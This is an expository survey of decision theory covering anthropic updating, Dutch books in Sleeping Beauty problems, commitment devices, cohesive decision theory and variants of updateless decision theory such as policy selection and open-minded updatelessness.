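The results so far assume that anything correlated with the agent is an exact copy of it. Cooper and colleagues ask how far this assumption can be relaxed. If a predictor is right 75% of the time, the agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin, fills box B at random on heads, and on tails simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. By SIA, the probability that the agent is the simulation is 1/3, so for a CDT agent one-boxing is better by about $332,667. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the predictor really works this way.

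Other cases need more simulations. Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who decides twice with her memory erased in between, and who counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks that Theodora will cooperate each time with probability

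F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This is equivalent to Theodora running three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening and following the majority with probability 5/6. With six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation. As a CDT agent, she can stick to cooperating with probability about 0.88, which is the best policy, worth about 2.19. She can also stick to always defecting, worth about 2.08, or to cooperating with probability about 0.36, which is the worst policy, worth about 1.68.

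Cooper and colleagues prove that an exact model with a fixed number of simulations exists only when F is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. If F is merely continuous, models can approximate it increasingly well by adding simulations. Each model has at least one policy that is stable under CDT and gets closer to the best ones as the models improve, though other stable policies may approach something worse. If F is differentiable, the agent doesn't need simulations. It can instead use a rule called Generalised Generalised Thirding, which gives some probability to being anything whose behaviour depends on its policy, weighted by how strongly that thing responds to small changes in the policy. Every policy that is best by the prior is then stable for a CDT agent. Unlike an updateless CDT agent, such an agent can cooperate with its twin because it thinks it might be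 the twin.

If F can jump, no rule of this kind always works. Cooper and colleagues prove this for any rule that assigns positive probability to being an exact copy whenever one may exist, and zero probability to being in a situation that cannot occur. Their proof also assumes that everything that depends on the agent randomises independently each time it acts.

These results show that a causal agent can regard the best policy as rational, but they don't give it a way to find that policy. The beliefs involved are also odd. For example, a woman who can see that her shoes are black may have to give some probability to being her twin, whose shoes are brown. Many different sets of weights fit the same problem, and the only reason to choose any of them is that it makes the best policy stable, which is hard to see as evidence about where one is.

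### EDT in small and large worlds

EDT with SSA uses the rule from the previous section, which discards only the worlds in which nobody sees what the agent sees. It needs less machinery, but its behaviour depends on the size of the world. It two-boxes in transparent Newcomb if there is only one agent and the predictor reads the agent's code without running a conscious copy.

Suppose that 1,000 copies of the agent play the game on separate planets with separate predictors, each right 99% of the time, and that the agent values the copies' total winnings. Even if its policy is to take both boxes, the chance that no copy sees a full box is only about 4 in 100,000, so the agent rules out almost nothing when it sees a full box. It compares an expected total of about $990 million for one-boxing with $11 million for two-boxing, as it would using the prior, and takes one box.

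Two planets are enough to make an agent that cares about the total winnings take only one box. When it sees a full box on one planet, it still doesn't know whether the box on the other is full, and its choice is evidence about that. Given at least one full box, the expected total is about $1.98 million if the agent would take one box and $1.01 million if it would take both. A selfish agent takes both boxes however many planets there are, because it cares only about the box it can see.

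So whether EDT with SSA gives the updateless answer in transparent Newcomb depends on facts that seem irrelevant to the choice, such as whether there are other planets or whether the predictor runs a simulation that sees a full box. A reader of Christiano's post concluded that the SSA step is unnecessary. It changes no decision in ordinary problems, and where it does change one, it leads to two-boxing.

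### The copying lottery

Another comment under Christiano's post describes what can go wrong if an EDT agent uses SIA instead. The agent cares only about how much money a certain charity receives. It has $10, which it can donate or spend on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. It can also cheaply create up to 1,000 copies of itself in any state of mind.

By the prior, buying the ticket is worth $1 to the charity, so the agent should donate the $10. But consider the policy of buying the ticket and, after a win, creating 1,000 copies whose experiences match the agent's present ones. A winning world would then contain 1,001 observers in the agent's position, and a losing world only one. SIA gives winning a probability of

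(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01 / 11 = 0.91.

The agent expects the charity to receive $91, so it buys the ticket. The copies don't increase the donation and only make winning look likely. An agent using SSA would still give winning a probability of 1%, so it would donate the $10 instead.

### Bets that are sure to lose

The betting prices in the table above suggest that CDT with SSA and EDT with SIA are both open to Dutch books. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) explains one that Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. Each time she wakes, he offers another that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If she accepts every bet, she loses 5 whichever way the coin lands, because on tails she makes the waking bet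 twice.

A CDT halfer considers all these bets fair, so a small bonus is enough to make her accept them. An EDT halfer refuses the waking bet because she compares a gain of 10 on heads with a loss of 20 on tails. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses this difference to defend the halfer position and argues that CDT is unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) describes a Dutch book that Rachael Briggs published in 2010 against EDT agents who use SIA. With one choice of stakes, the Sunday bet wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, and each waking bet loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. On waking, Beauty assigns tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to win the waking bet twice if the coin landed tails. She values it at 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67, and accepts. The Sunday bet is also favourable,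 but together the bets lose her $2 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

Briggs also argued that CDT thirders and EDT halfers are immune to Dutch books. Conitzer points out that the proof relies on Beauty having the same information at every awakening. In his example, she wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. The Sunday bet costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. The waking bet, which the bookmaker offers only in white and black rooms, costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's.

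| Second coin | Sunday bet | Waking bets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +22 | −24, once | −2 |
| Opposite | −20 | +9, twice | −2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. Three of the four possible pairs of coin results include exactly one white room, and the fourth includes none, so SIA and SSA both give "opposite" a probability of 2/3. White and black are symmetric in the problem, so if Beauty follows EDT, she takes accepting now as evidence that she also accepts in a black room. She values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts. A CDT agent refuses because it would pay 24 for an expected payout of 22.

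Conitzer traces the mistake to the worlds that the EDT agent has ruled out. When she counts what she does in black rooms, she includes her gains there if the coin lands "opposite", but she leaves out the one case in which accepting in a black room loses money, because seeing white has ruled it out. Under the prior, the policy of accepting waking bets is worth 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3, so an EDT agent that didn't update would refuse them.

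An EDT agent could also refuse the bet by holding its response to black rooms fixed, as in Oesterheld's version of EDT with SSA. The waking bet would then be worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2. But the agent would have to ignore an obvious correlation. Oesterheld himself suggests that the agent should identify with everything perfectly correlated with it, even things that see something different. Beauty would then count white and black awakenings as the same position. Every world contains at least one such awakening, so she would not rule out any world and would refuse the bet.

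### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

DiGiovanni thinks that an EDT agent may nonetheless use SIA, or SSA with all observers as the reference class. In Briggs's case, he thinks that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will see that the bets together lose money and commit to taking only the Sunday bet. If she cannot commit, she will believe when she wakes that tails is likely. The waking bet is favourable given that belief, whether or not she has already made the Sunday bet, so he sees no reason for her to refuse it.

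One objection is that an agent that would commit to ignoring a belief doesn't really hold it. DiGiovanni replies that EDT compares only the available acts. A commitment makes some acts unavailable, so the agent may be bound to an act that it wouldn't otherwise choose given its beliefs. This answers the objection, but a Beauty who had no chance to commit still loses $2 for certain.

DiGiovanni also argues that the sure-loss test doesn't favour SSA, even for someone committed to EDT, because if a sure loss counts against SIA, Conitzer's example counts against SSA as well. The double counting also disappears if the agent follows CDT or doesn't care about its copies, so someone who chose an updating rule to avoid it would have to adjust their opinion about a coin to fit their decision theory and how altruistic they are. He knows of no other subject on which people form beliefs this way. He thinks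 people should judge SIA and SSA by principles of good reasoning that they accept regardless of their decision theory. Christiano allows simplicity to guide the choice of a prior, and DiGiovanni sees no principled reason to exclude similar considerations when choosing how to update.

This is a good reason not to adopt SSA just because it goes well with EDT, and an equally good reason not to adopt the specially weighted beliefs that make CDT agree with the prior. But it doesn't recover the policy that is best according to the prior. DiGiovanni accepts that an agent facing counterfactual mugging without having committed to pay should refuse, since the world in which the coin landed the other way doesn't exist. He grants that he can't prove someone wrong who takes choosing by the prior as a basic principle. He adds that it doesn't matter which self-location rule an updateless EDT agent uses,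 because its choices don't depend on the resulting beliefs.

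## Commitments made by an agent that updates

DiGiovanni thinks that Beauty can avoid a sure loss by committing herself on Sunday. If commitments can do this in general, nobody needs to change EDT. The agent still updates and chooses single acts by their news value, but it gets the results of an updateless theory by committing before it learns anything that would change its choice.

### Paying to bind oneself, or not to look

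In transparent Newcomb with a 99% accurate predictor, an EDT agent can leave a deposit of $1,001 before looking at the boxes, which it loses only if it sees that box B is full and takes both boxes. Once it sees the million, taking both would gain $1,000 and lose $1,001, so it takes only box B. Leaving the deposit is also evidence that the predictor foresaw the deposit and the choice that follows from it, so the arrangement is worth $979,010, the full difference in expected payoff between the best policy and the agent's usual one.

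The agent must know itself well enough to see that it needs the deposit. If it wrongly expects to take one box anyway, it will see no use for the deposit. It must also act before it sees the boxes, though not necessarily before the prediction. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes a predictor who makes the prediction before the agent is born. An EDT agent can still bind itself and expect the million, while a CDT agent ends up with $1,000, for the same reason that it declines to sign a contract after Omega's scan.

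Avoiding information is a cruder way to get the same result. Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a version of the earlier exercise in which experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent pays too, but they think this is less damaging to EDT than it sounds. The agent would rather commit to one-boxing and keep its dollar, and it pays only because it can't make that commitment.

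A blindfold would not help in transparent Newcomb, because the predictor predicts what the agent would do if it saw a full box. A blindfolded agent that would take both boxes if it looked still gets an empty box B 99% of the time. The deposit works because it changes what the agent would do if it saw a full box.

Frank Arntzenius devised a case in which the unwelcome information comes from a predictor who has no influence on the prizes. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win its bet. If she says "win", the Red Sox bet pays $2 and the Yankees bet pays $1; if she says "lose", the Red Sox bet costs $1 and the Yankees bet costs $2. So an EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox and should expect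 to lose $7 over the ten games. As Meacham points out, an EDT agent that could bind itself beforehand would always bet on the Yankees and expect to win $7. If it couldn't bind itself, it would pay up to $1.40 a game to avoid hearing the predictions.

In these cases, the agent pays to prevent a later choice that it now thinks is bad. Isaacs and Levinstein's own example, Torture, has no such choice. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, and is otherwise green. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. He forgets the first round before the second begins, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

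In a refined version, a second coin determines which round has a bright light and which a dim one, so John never has the same experience twice and the main theories of self-location agree. Suppose he sees a dim red light. His probability of torture is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does. It is lower if he pays because payers see more red lights, which makes red weaker evidence of tails. If he dreads torture enough, he should pay according to EDT. The payment doesn't affect the coin, and no later decision of any value depends on it.

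A commitment would correct this mistake too. Before the first light, John's probability of being tortured is one half whatever his policy is, and a policy of paying costs him $1.09 on average. An EDT agent would therefore commit to refusing.

### What a commitment can cover

In counterfactual mugging, whether an EDT agent commits to paying depends on when it gets the chance. With a 99% accurate Omega, the prior expected value is $4,900 for a policy of paying and $50 for a policy of refusing. An EDT agent that doesn't yet know how the coin fell would therefore spend up to $4,850 on a contract that binds it to pay. An agent that has already seen tails would not sign the contract even for free, because signing would only lose it $100.

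Between these extremes, the agent may have a hint about the coin. If its probability for tails is t, committing gains

(1 − t) × $9,800 − t × $100,

which is positive as long as t is below about 0.99. An agent that knows the coin landed *heads*, but not what Omega predicted, will also commit, because doing so is good news about the prediction and it will never have to pay. So an EDT agent can bind itself under quite strong evidence of tails, but not once it is sure.

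An agent cannot make a separate commitment for every problem it might meet. It can instead make one general commitment, as early as possible, to act in each future problem as it would now commit to act if it knew the problem was coming. In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Stastny calls an agent that began with a decision theory X and modified itself in this way "Son of X".

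A Son of X's behavior depends on what it believed when it made the commitment. Suppose an EDT agent sees one coin land tails on Monday, makes its general commitment on Tuesday, and sees another coin land tails on Wednesday. If Omega later asks for money because of each coin, the agent pays for Wednesday's but not for Monday's, because it is updateless only about what it learned after making the commitment.

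What the agent does after committing also depends on its original theory. Suppose that a predictor scans an EDT agent and a CDT agent on Monday, and both commit themselves on Tuesday. When they meet this predictor, Son of EDT takes one box and Son of CDT takes both, because only EDT endorses committing to one box after the scan. If the predictor scans them on Wednesday instead, both take one box. This makes a Son of X awkward as an ideal, because one can't know what it will do without knowing its original theory, the date it changed and everything it believed on that date.

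Meacham considers a version of transparent Newcomb in which the agent has no chance to commit before it knows what the boxes contain, because its first beliefs already include their contents. An EDT agent then takes both boxes even if it can bind itself, and usually ends up poor. Meacham denies that it should feel any regret, because it never expected one-boxing to earn it more. In the ordinary version, the agent does expect in advance that one-boxers will do better, and takes both boxes anyway.

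### Acting as one would have committed

Some philosophers attribute all the losses to the agent's inability to bind itself. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that if a theory gives bad results only for agents who cannot bind themselves, those results do not count against the theory. In one of their cases, which has no predictor, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on, and offers them to Eve in turn within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, with the whole apple worth 1 unit, but she loses 10 units if she eats infinitely many. No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she takes each one and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some finite number.

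Meacham rejects the excuse. When Eve can bind herself, she has more options and so faces a different problem. Her success there is irrelevant to how the theory handles this one. The excuse would be fair if no theory could do better without the power to bind oneself, but Meacham describes one that can. Under *cohesive decision theory*, the agent performs the act it would have bound itself to at the start, whether or not it had the chance to bind itself.

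The theory ranks comprehensive strategies, which give an act for every decision problem the agent might face. A decision problem here consists of the agent's beliefs at that time, its utilities and its available acts. If S is a strategy, its value is

Σ ic(w, S) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds w, iu is the agent's initial utility function, and ic(w, S) is the initial probability of w on the supposition that the agent follows S. In the evidential version, this is the conditional probability of w given S, which makes the theory a form of policy-level EDT with the agent's initial beliefs as the prior. There is a causal version as well.

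The agent's initial beliefs determine which strategy it chooses, but it still uses what it has learned, because a strategy can make its acts depend on current beliefs, as in "take an umbrella when you think rain is likely". Using initial utilities is harder to defend. Taken literally, the formula requires an adult who valued only sweets as a child to keep choosing as if only sweets mattered. Meacham's second version uses present utilities instead, and averages over what the agent now thinks its initial beliefs might have been.

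XOR blackmail gives a supporter of EDT a good reason to want some rule of this kind. The homeowner would have bound herself to refuse if she had known about the predictor earlier, but she first hears of him from the letter. Under the cohesive rule, she refuses anyway. But the rule doesn't make her refuse every demand. A harsher predictor might write to her once a year, and put termites in the house beforehand if and only if he predicts that she won't pay. Her policy would then affect whether she has termites, not just how many letters she gets, so she would have bound herself to pay $1,000 to avoid a loss of $1,000,000.

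Acting on a hypothetical commitment is risky because, unlike a real one, it does not ensure that the agent will follow through. Meacham gives the example of an alcoholic who enjoys the company at a bar but will probably drink if she goes. Suppose that an evening at the bar is worth 10 to her if she doesn't drink and −50 if she does, that staying at home is worth 5, and that she has an 80% chance of drinking if she goes. EDT assigns going a value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 50 = −38, so it recommends staying at home. Cohesive decision theory recommends going, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, which is worth 10. This recommendation assumes that she will abstain as reliably as if she had bound herself to, although she has made no such commitment.

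### Why an unmade commitment should bind

A real contract gives the agent a motive to keep it, such as the $1,001 deposit, but a commitment that the agent would have made and didn't gives no such motive. Meacham reports that several people asked him why they should do what seems reasonable by their initial beliefs instead of their current ones. He replies that the question is circular if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current beliefs. If the question is why anyone should accept the cohesive theory, he answers that it gives the intuitively right results in more cases.

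That answer is most convincing in cases such as the Yankees bets, where few people would defend the agent that loses. It is much less convincing for counterfactual mugging, since many people's intuition is to keep the $100. Meacham himself lists one-boxing in transparent Newcomb among the counterintuitive consequences of the evidential version.

Another answer appeals to loyalty. A person can resolve, once and for all, to act as they would have committed themselves to act. When a problem arises, they keep the resolution in order to cooperate with their past self, even if they think the act itself is irrational. Similarly, people sometimes get up early because they decided to the night before. A person who acts for this reason also doesn't have to believe that they can influence the past or that unrealised worlds exist.

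Whether such a resolution is good depends on which of the person's estimates we use, even though it only requires acts that it would have been good to commit to. For problems that depend on facts the person has yet to learn, the resolution is good by today's estimate. For a coin that they saw land tails this morning, paying is good by yesterday's estimate, but by today's it loses $100. A resolution made this afternoon therefore gives them no reason to pay for this morning's coin unless they already care about yesterday's point of view.

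There is also not always an earlier self who could have made the commitment. In Nesov's problem, the agent first hears of the game when Omega reports the toss, so it never knew the rules without knowing the result. The commitment belongs to an imaginary version of the agent that knows about Omega but has forgotten the result. Using the beliefs of an actual earlier self can be worse, because the agent may have held beliefs as a child that it now has good reason to reject. Meacham suggests using beliefs held on no evidence at all, or the initial beliefs of an ideal person in the agent's situation, but these are choices of prior, not the beliefs of someone who actually made a commitment.

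A comment under Stastny's post replaces the single past self with a set of agreements among possible versions of the agent. If Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, one version might know that the digit is odd, another might believe that it is even, and a third might not know. The version that knows may see no reason to bargain with the one that is wrong. But it has reason to deal with the uncertain version, which can't dismiss the version that believes the digit is even. On this view, the agent need not adopt one policy from one standpoint, and how far back it should go depends on which versions of itself it has reason to deal with.

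### Four reasons for paying Omega

Stastny distinguishes four motivations that could persuade someone who was not born updateless to act in an updateless way. They lead to the same actions when the agent had time to prepare, but can lead to different ones when it had none.

The first commitment is the general one that produces a Son of X. If an agent saw tails before it could commit, this commitment gives it no reason to pay.

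The second is concern for worlds other than the one the agent observes, perhaps because the agent thinks they are real. This can justify paying even if the agent had no early chance to commit. Suppose the agent values a dollar in the heads world at w times a dollar in its own. Paying then gains w × $9,800 and costs $100, so the agent pays if w is above about 1% and refuses if it doesn't care about the heads world at all.

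The third is the thought that the agent might be the simulation Omega runs to make its prediction. If paying in the simulation earns $10,000, the agent needs only about a 1% probability of being simulated for paying to be worthwhile. But Stastny notes that this conflicts with the problem's rule that Omega is honest. If the simulation runs only when the coin lands heads, telling the simulated agent that it landed tails is a lie. An agent that fully trusts Omega on this point must assign zero probability to being that simulation.

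The last is dissatisfaction with every alternative. Someone might reject CDT because of Newcomb's problem and EDT because of XOR blackmail, and then notice that even a Son of X refuses to pay if it already knows the result when it first comes into existence. Stastny doesn't think this refusal is clearly a defect. If Omega used a digit of pi and the agent has always known that digit, the world in which Omega hands over the prize is impossible, and a natural way to win is to keep the money. Stastny thinks the trouble that updating agents have with self-location, including the Dutch books, is a better argument for UDT and makes up most of the case for it.

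These reasons also require different evidence. EDT agents would pay for a contract, which supports the first reason but doesn't show that the heads world matters or that Omega runs simulations.

### Whether an updateless agent would change itself

An EDT agent that foresees transparent Newcomb wants to become a different kind of agent. Demski and colleagues examine whether Dai's agents would ever want this, partly because designers of AI systems need to know whether a system will keep its safeguards. They count an act as self-modifying if it fixes how the agent will respond to some other observation. Each such act has an imitation that looks the same from the outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot might only pretend to use a soldering iron on its own circuits.

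The earlier result for UDT1.1, that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, assumes that the environment rewards only outward behaviour. The result therefore doesn't cover environments that reward agents for rewriting themselves or punish them for the programming language they use.

A UDT1 agent can have a reason to modify itself. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that it is in the second round. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, UDT1 picks red. The agent would prefer to press green and modify itself so that its other choice is also green, because that would guarantee $10.

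Their main theorem for UDT1 rules out such cases with five assumptions:

- Each self-modification fixes exactly one response, to a different observation, and the response that it fixes is not itself a self-modification.
- A self-modifying act is worth the same as its imitation together with the supposition that the agent's policy already includes the fixed response.
- The agent is certain that the response UDT1 selects for the other observation is also the one that belongs to the best pair of responses.
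- If the agent supposes only that its other response will be "whichever belongs to the best pair", its expected utility is at least as high as if it knew which response that was.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT1, though it need not know what UDT1 will select.

The proof compares a self-modification at an observation o with the ordinary acts available at o. The self-modification would fix the agent's response to an observation o′.

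1. By the second assumption, the modification is worth the same as an ordinary act at o combined with a particular response at o′.
2. This is worth no more than the best such combination.
3. By the fourth assumption, the agent expects at least as much from the best act at o if it supposes that its response at o′ will be whichever one belongs to the best pair.
4. By the third, that is the response UDT1 would select at o′ anyway.
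5. By the fifth, the agent is already certain that it will follow UDT1 there, so supposing it adds nothing. What remains is the value of an ordinary act at o.

The modification is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary act. The third assumption fails in the example with the red and green buttons, because an agent choosing separately for the second round can choose red even though the best pair of choices is green and green.

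Demski and colleagues call their results preliminary sketches. They assume that the agent's modifications always succeed. They suspect that the limit of one change at a time could be relaxed a good deal, but not removed for an agent that learns from experience, because such an agent could never finish observing the effects of a permanent change. The proof also relies on an agent with probabilities about its own probabilities, and the known method for handling these consistently is too demanding to compute.

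Even where the assumptions hold, the theorems show only that the agent has no *strict* preference for changing itself. It could be indifferent and change itself anyway. Because the agent evaluates every modification using its own prior, an agent with an unreasonable prior would also have no strict preference for changing itself.

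## Which prior to choose from, and how much to ignore

An updateless agent judges every policy, and every change to itself, by a prior that it never revises, so its choices can be no better than that prior. In counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor, let p be the prior probability of the coin result for which Omega would hand over $10,000. A policy of paying has an expected gain of p × $10,000 and an expected cost of (1 − p) × $100, so it is better than refusing only if p is greater than 1/101, or just under 1%. The problem stipulates a fair coin, and people who discuss it usually give the agent a prior of one half. But a real agent has to get its prior from somewhere before it knows which problems it will face.

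### Lizard World

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), Demski imagines an updateless agent whose prior gave it an even chance of living on Earth or in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to choose as an updating agent would. The agent has known for years that it lives on Earth, but it still refuses Omega if the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, because refusing Omega on Earth is part of the policy they reward. If the prior chance of Lizard World was only one in a million, a reward above about $4.95 billion would have the same effect. An updating agent would have stopped considering Lizard World when it first saw Earth.

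A designer cannot easily avoid this by choosing a narrower prior, because an agent that has to learn what kind of world it lives in must start with some weight on many possibilities, and some of these will be strange.

One reader objected that updating agents have the same problem, since one might start out convinced that a god rewards people after death for never eating apples. Demski replied that evidence can lower an updating agent's probability for such a god, but cannot lower the weight that an updateless agent gives to the lizards. Another reader suggested that worlds with the opposite rewards might cancel the lizards out. Demski agreed that he had overstated his case, but still expected strange worlds to affect many of the agent's choices unless someone designed the prior to prevent it.

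In Demski's other example, which has no strange worlds, Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which it predicted payment. After 100 weeks the agent has handed over $10,000, and by its prior the next payment is as good a bargain as the first. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay at first would eventually feel foolish. A reader pointed out that this resembles a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. That is correct if the agent values every dollar equally, so the example tests how firmly someone accepts the original argument for paying but doesn't add a new argument against paying.

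### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Omega could also use the trillionth digit of pi. It asks the agent for $100 if the digit is odd, and pays $10,000 if the digit is even and the agent would have paid had it been odd. Suppose Omega picked this digit without knowing its value, so the agent has no reason to think the game is rigged. The agent can calculate the digit. *Logical updatelessness* means choosing by the probabilities one had before working out such facts.

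An agent whose prior already includes the digit gives the rewarding case a probability of 0 and refuses to pay. An agent that follows the textbook rules of probability has such a prior, because those rules assign probability 1 to every logical truth. But an agent whose prior includes no mathematics at all cannot compare the two policies. To find out that paying would earn $10,000, it must work out what Omega's prediction method returns for an agent with its code, which is a mathematical question, like the digit. It even needs arithmetic to multiply $10,000 by one half. So to pay Omega for good reasons, an agent must use some mathematical facts and ignore others.

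Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, sees this trade-off in every piece of information. Knowing the digit might help the agent elsewhere, for example if someone offers a prize for naming it. But if the agent lets the digit influence all its choices, it gives up the $10,000 it could have had in the other case. Soto argues that the agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

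Yudkowsky replied under the post that he did not recognise updatelessness as a fear of information. For an updateless agent, he wrote, learning just means responding to news as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. He is right about an agent that has already settled how it will respond to each thing it might learn. But Soto's problem arises earlier, when the agent is settling those responses. It has to use some stock of beliefs to do so, and a limited agent must decide how much to think before relying on them.

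### Choosing a policy early and using later results

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski had proposed a way to divide up the thinking. The proposal uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among simple programs. These programs trade shares that pay $1 if a statement is true, and the prices serve as probabilities. Another program proves theorems one after another, which settles the bets. Traders that find real patterns get richer and have more influence on prices, so the probabilities improve as the inductor runs.

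An agent that has time for n steps of this market does the following:

1. It runs the inductor for a smaller number of steps, f(n), and notes the prices.
2. It considers a set of policies, each of which is a program that takes the later prices as input and returns an act. By the early prices, it picks the policy π with the highest E[U | the agent selects π].
3. It runs the inductor for the full n steps and gives the results to the program it picked.

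This is policy-level EDT with the early prices as the prior. The agent also explores by occasionally selecting a policy at random. It can use anything it calculates after step f(n), but only as the chosen policy prescribes.

In the pi problem, the agent pays if the digit is too hard to calculate in f(n) steps. In XOR blackmail, it refuses to pay, for the same reason as other policy-level EDT agents.

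The method also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. An agent that calculates the predictor's move loses the correlation with it, as in Dai's sequential prisoner's dilemma, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without matching the agent's calculations, and leaves box B empty. After f(n) steps, however, the agent has not yet simulated the predictor, so selecting a one-boxing policy is still evidence that box B is full. This requires f(n) to be small enough for the predictor to reproduce the selection.

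Demski was less sure about the prisoner's dilemma. He thought an agent might select a policy of cooperating with slightly higher probability than it expects from the other player. Two such agents would push each other towards full cooperation, although each could gain by cooperating slightly less than the policy requires.

The policy an agent selects can depend on what the early market contains. Demski imagines a creator who reads an agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If the early prices leave it uncertain whether the agent exists, it selects a policy of planting flowers. If its starting axioms or sense data imply that it exists, it expects planting flowers only to make it worse off, so it doesn't plant them.

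### Why the stopping time looks arbitrary

An agent that stops after ten steps will pay Omega even when the outcome depends on digits it could have calculated in a thousand steps. But it also chooses its whole policy using prices that ten steps of trading have barely corrected. Demski considered this a real trade-off, because an agent that is willing to pay when the digits are easier to calculate must also take crazier possibilities seriously. He had no principle for choosing f and called the method a dirty hack, but said it solved more problems at once than any other he knew.

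Richard Ngo asked in a comment on the post why the agent shouldn't first run the inductor for an even shorter time and use those prices to decide how to use the prices at f(n). Soto replied that extra layers help in some cases, but the agent then has to decide more at the first layer, where it is least informed. The agent makes silly choices at a layer if it has learned too little by then, and loses the benefits of updatelessness if it has learned too much. Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent look for muggings at the very start and decide at once what to do about them. Demski answered that the initial prices are too poor for the agent to recognise a mugging.

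Demski thought that no choice of f would help in the Troll Bridge problem. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll destroys the bridge if and only if the agent crosses as a random exploration. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to destruction. It would then cross only when exploring, so crossing would lead to destruction. The agent can therefore prove that if this claim is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove the claim itself. So it crosses only when it explores, and the troll then destroys the bridge, as the agent expected. A smaller f only delays when the agent finds the proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Christiano doubted it in the comments, mainly because of how it combines Löb's theorem with claims that hold only for large enough n.

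Demski drew a more general lesson about counterfactuals. We can easily say what would happen if an agent acted differently because we see its problem from outside and can imagine other agents in its place. An agent inside the problem can get a similar view only by going back to an earlier state, in which it had worked out less. The view depends on how far back it goes, and Demski saw no reason to call any one view correct.

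### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

A prior can also leave out a possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility its prior left out.

Their example is based on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or "dare" (drive straight on). Alice plays against a predictor who foresees her policy and then moves first. If the predictor swerves and she dares, she gets 0. If he dares and she swerves, she gets −1. If both dare, they crash and she gets −10. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that Alice will dare whatever he does, so she adopts that policy.

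Then she sees the predictor dare, which makes her think of a crazy predictor, who dares whatever her policy is. Let c be the prior probability she now thinks she should have given this type. Always daring is worth −10c, because she crashes only against the crazy type. Swerving when he dares is worth −1, because both types dare against that policy.

Macé and colleagues propose that when an agent's awareness grows, it should do two things:

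- It replaces its prior with the one that, by its present standards, it should have had at the start over the larger set of possibilities.
- It follows the best policy by this new prior, among those that fit what it has already done.

If Alice now thinks she should have given each type a probability of one half, she swerves, because −1 is better than −5. If she thinks c should have been 5%, she dares, because −0.5 is better than −1. She then certainly crashes, since she has already seen him dare. An agent that updated would swerve in both cases, so Alice is still updateless about what she has seen and revises only the prior.

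But others can then exploit her. A normal predictor who foresees that she would choose c = 1/2 will dare *in order to* make her think of the crazy type, and she will swerve. She then gets −1, although she would have got 0 if she had never reconsidered. Macé and colleagues also define a rule under which the agent keeps its old policy whenever revising that policy would let others exploit the agent. Under this rule Alice keeps daring, which is worth −5 by her revised prior. They show that no rule can always be both optimal by the revised prior and safe from exploitation, and they prefer optimality. An agent that ignored every new idea would also be safe, but it might then ignore the discovery that the rules of the game forbid the move it had planned.

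They leave open how the agent should choose its new prior. One proposal in the philosophical literature is to keep the probabilities of the old possibilities in the same ratios. Critics reply that a new possibility can be a reason to change those ratios.

### Accepting facts after a delay

Open-mindedness in this sense would not stop an agent from paying Omega every week, because the agent knew about both possible results of the toss from the start. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, describes a broader aim of letting some probabilities change without fully updating on the evidence.

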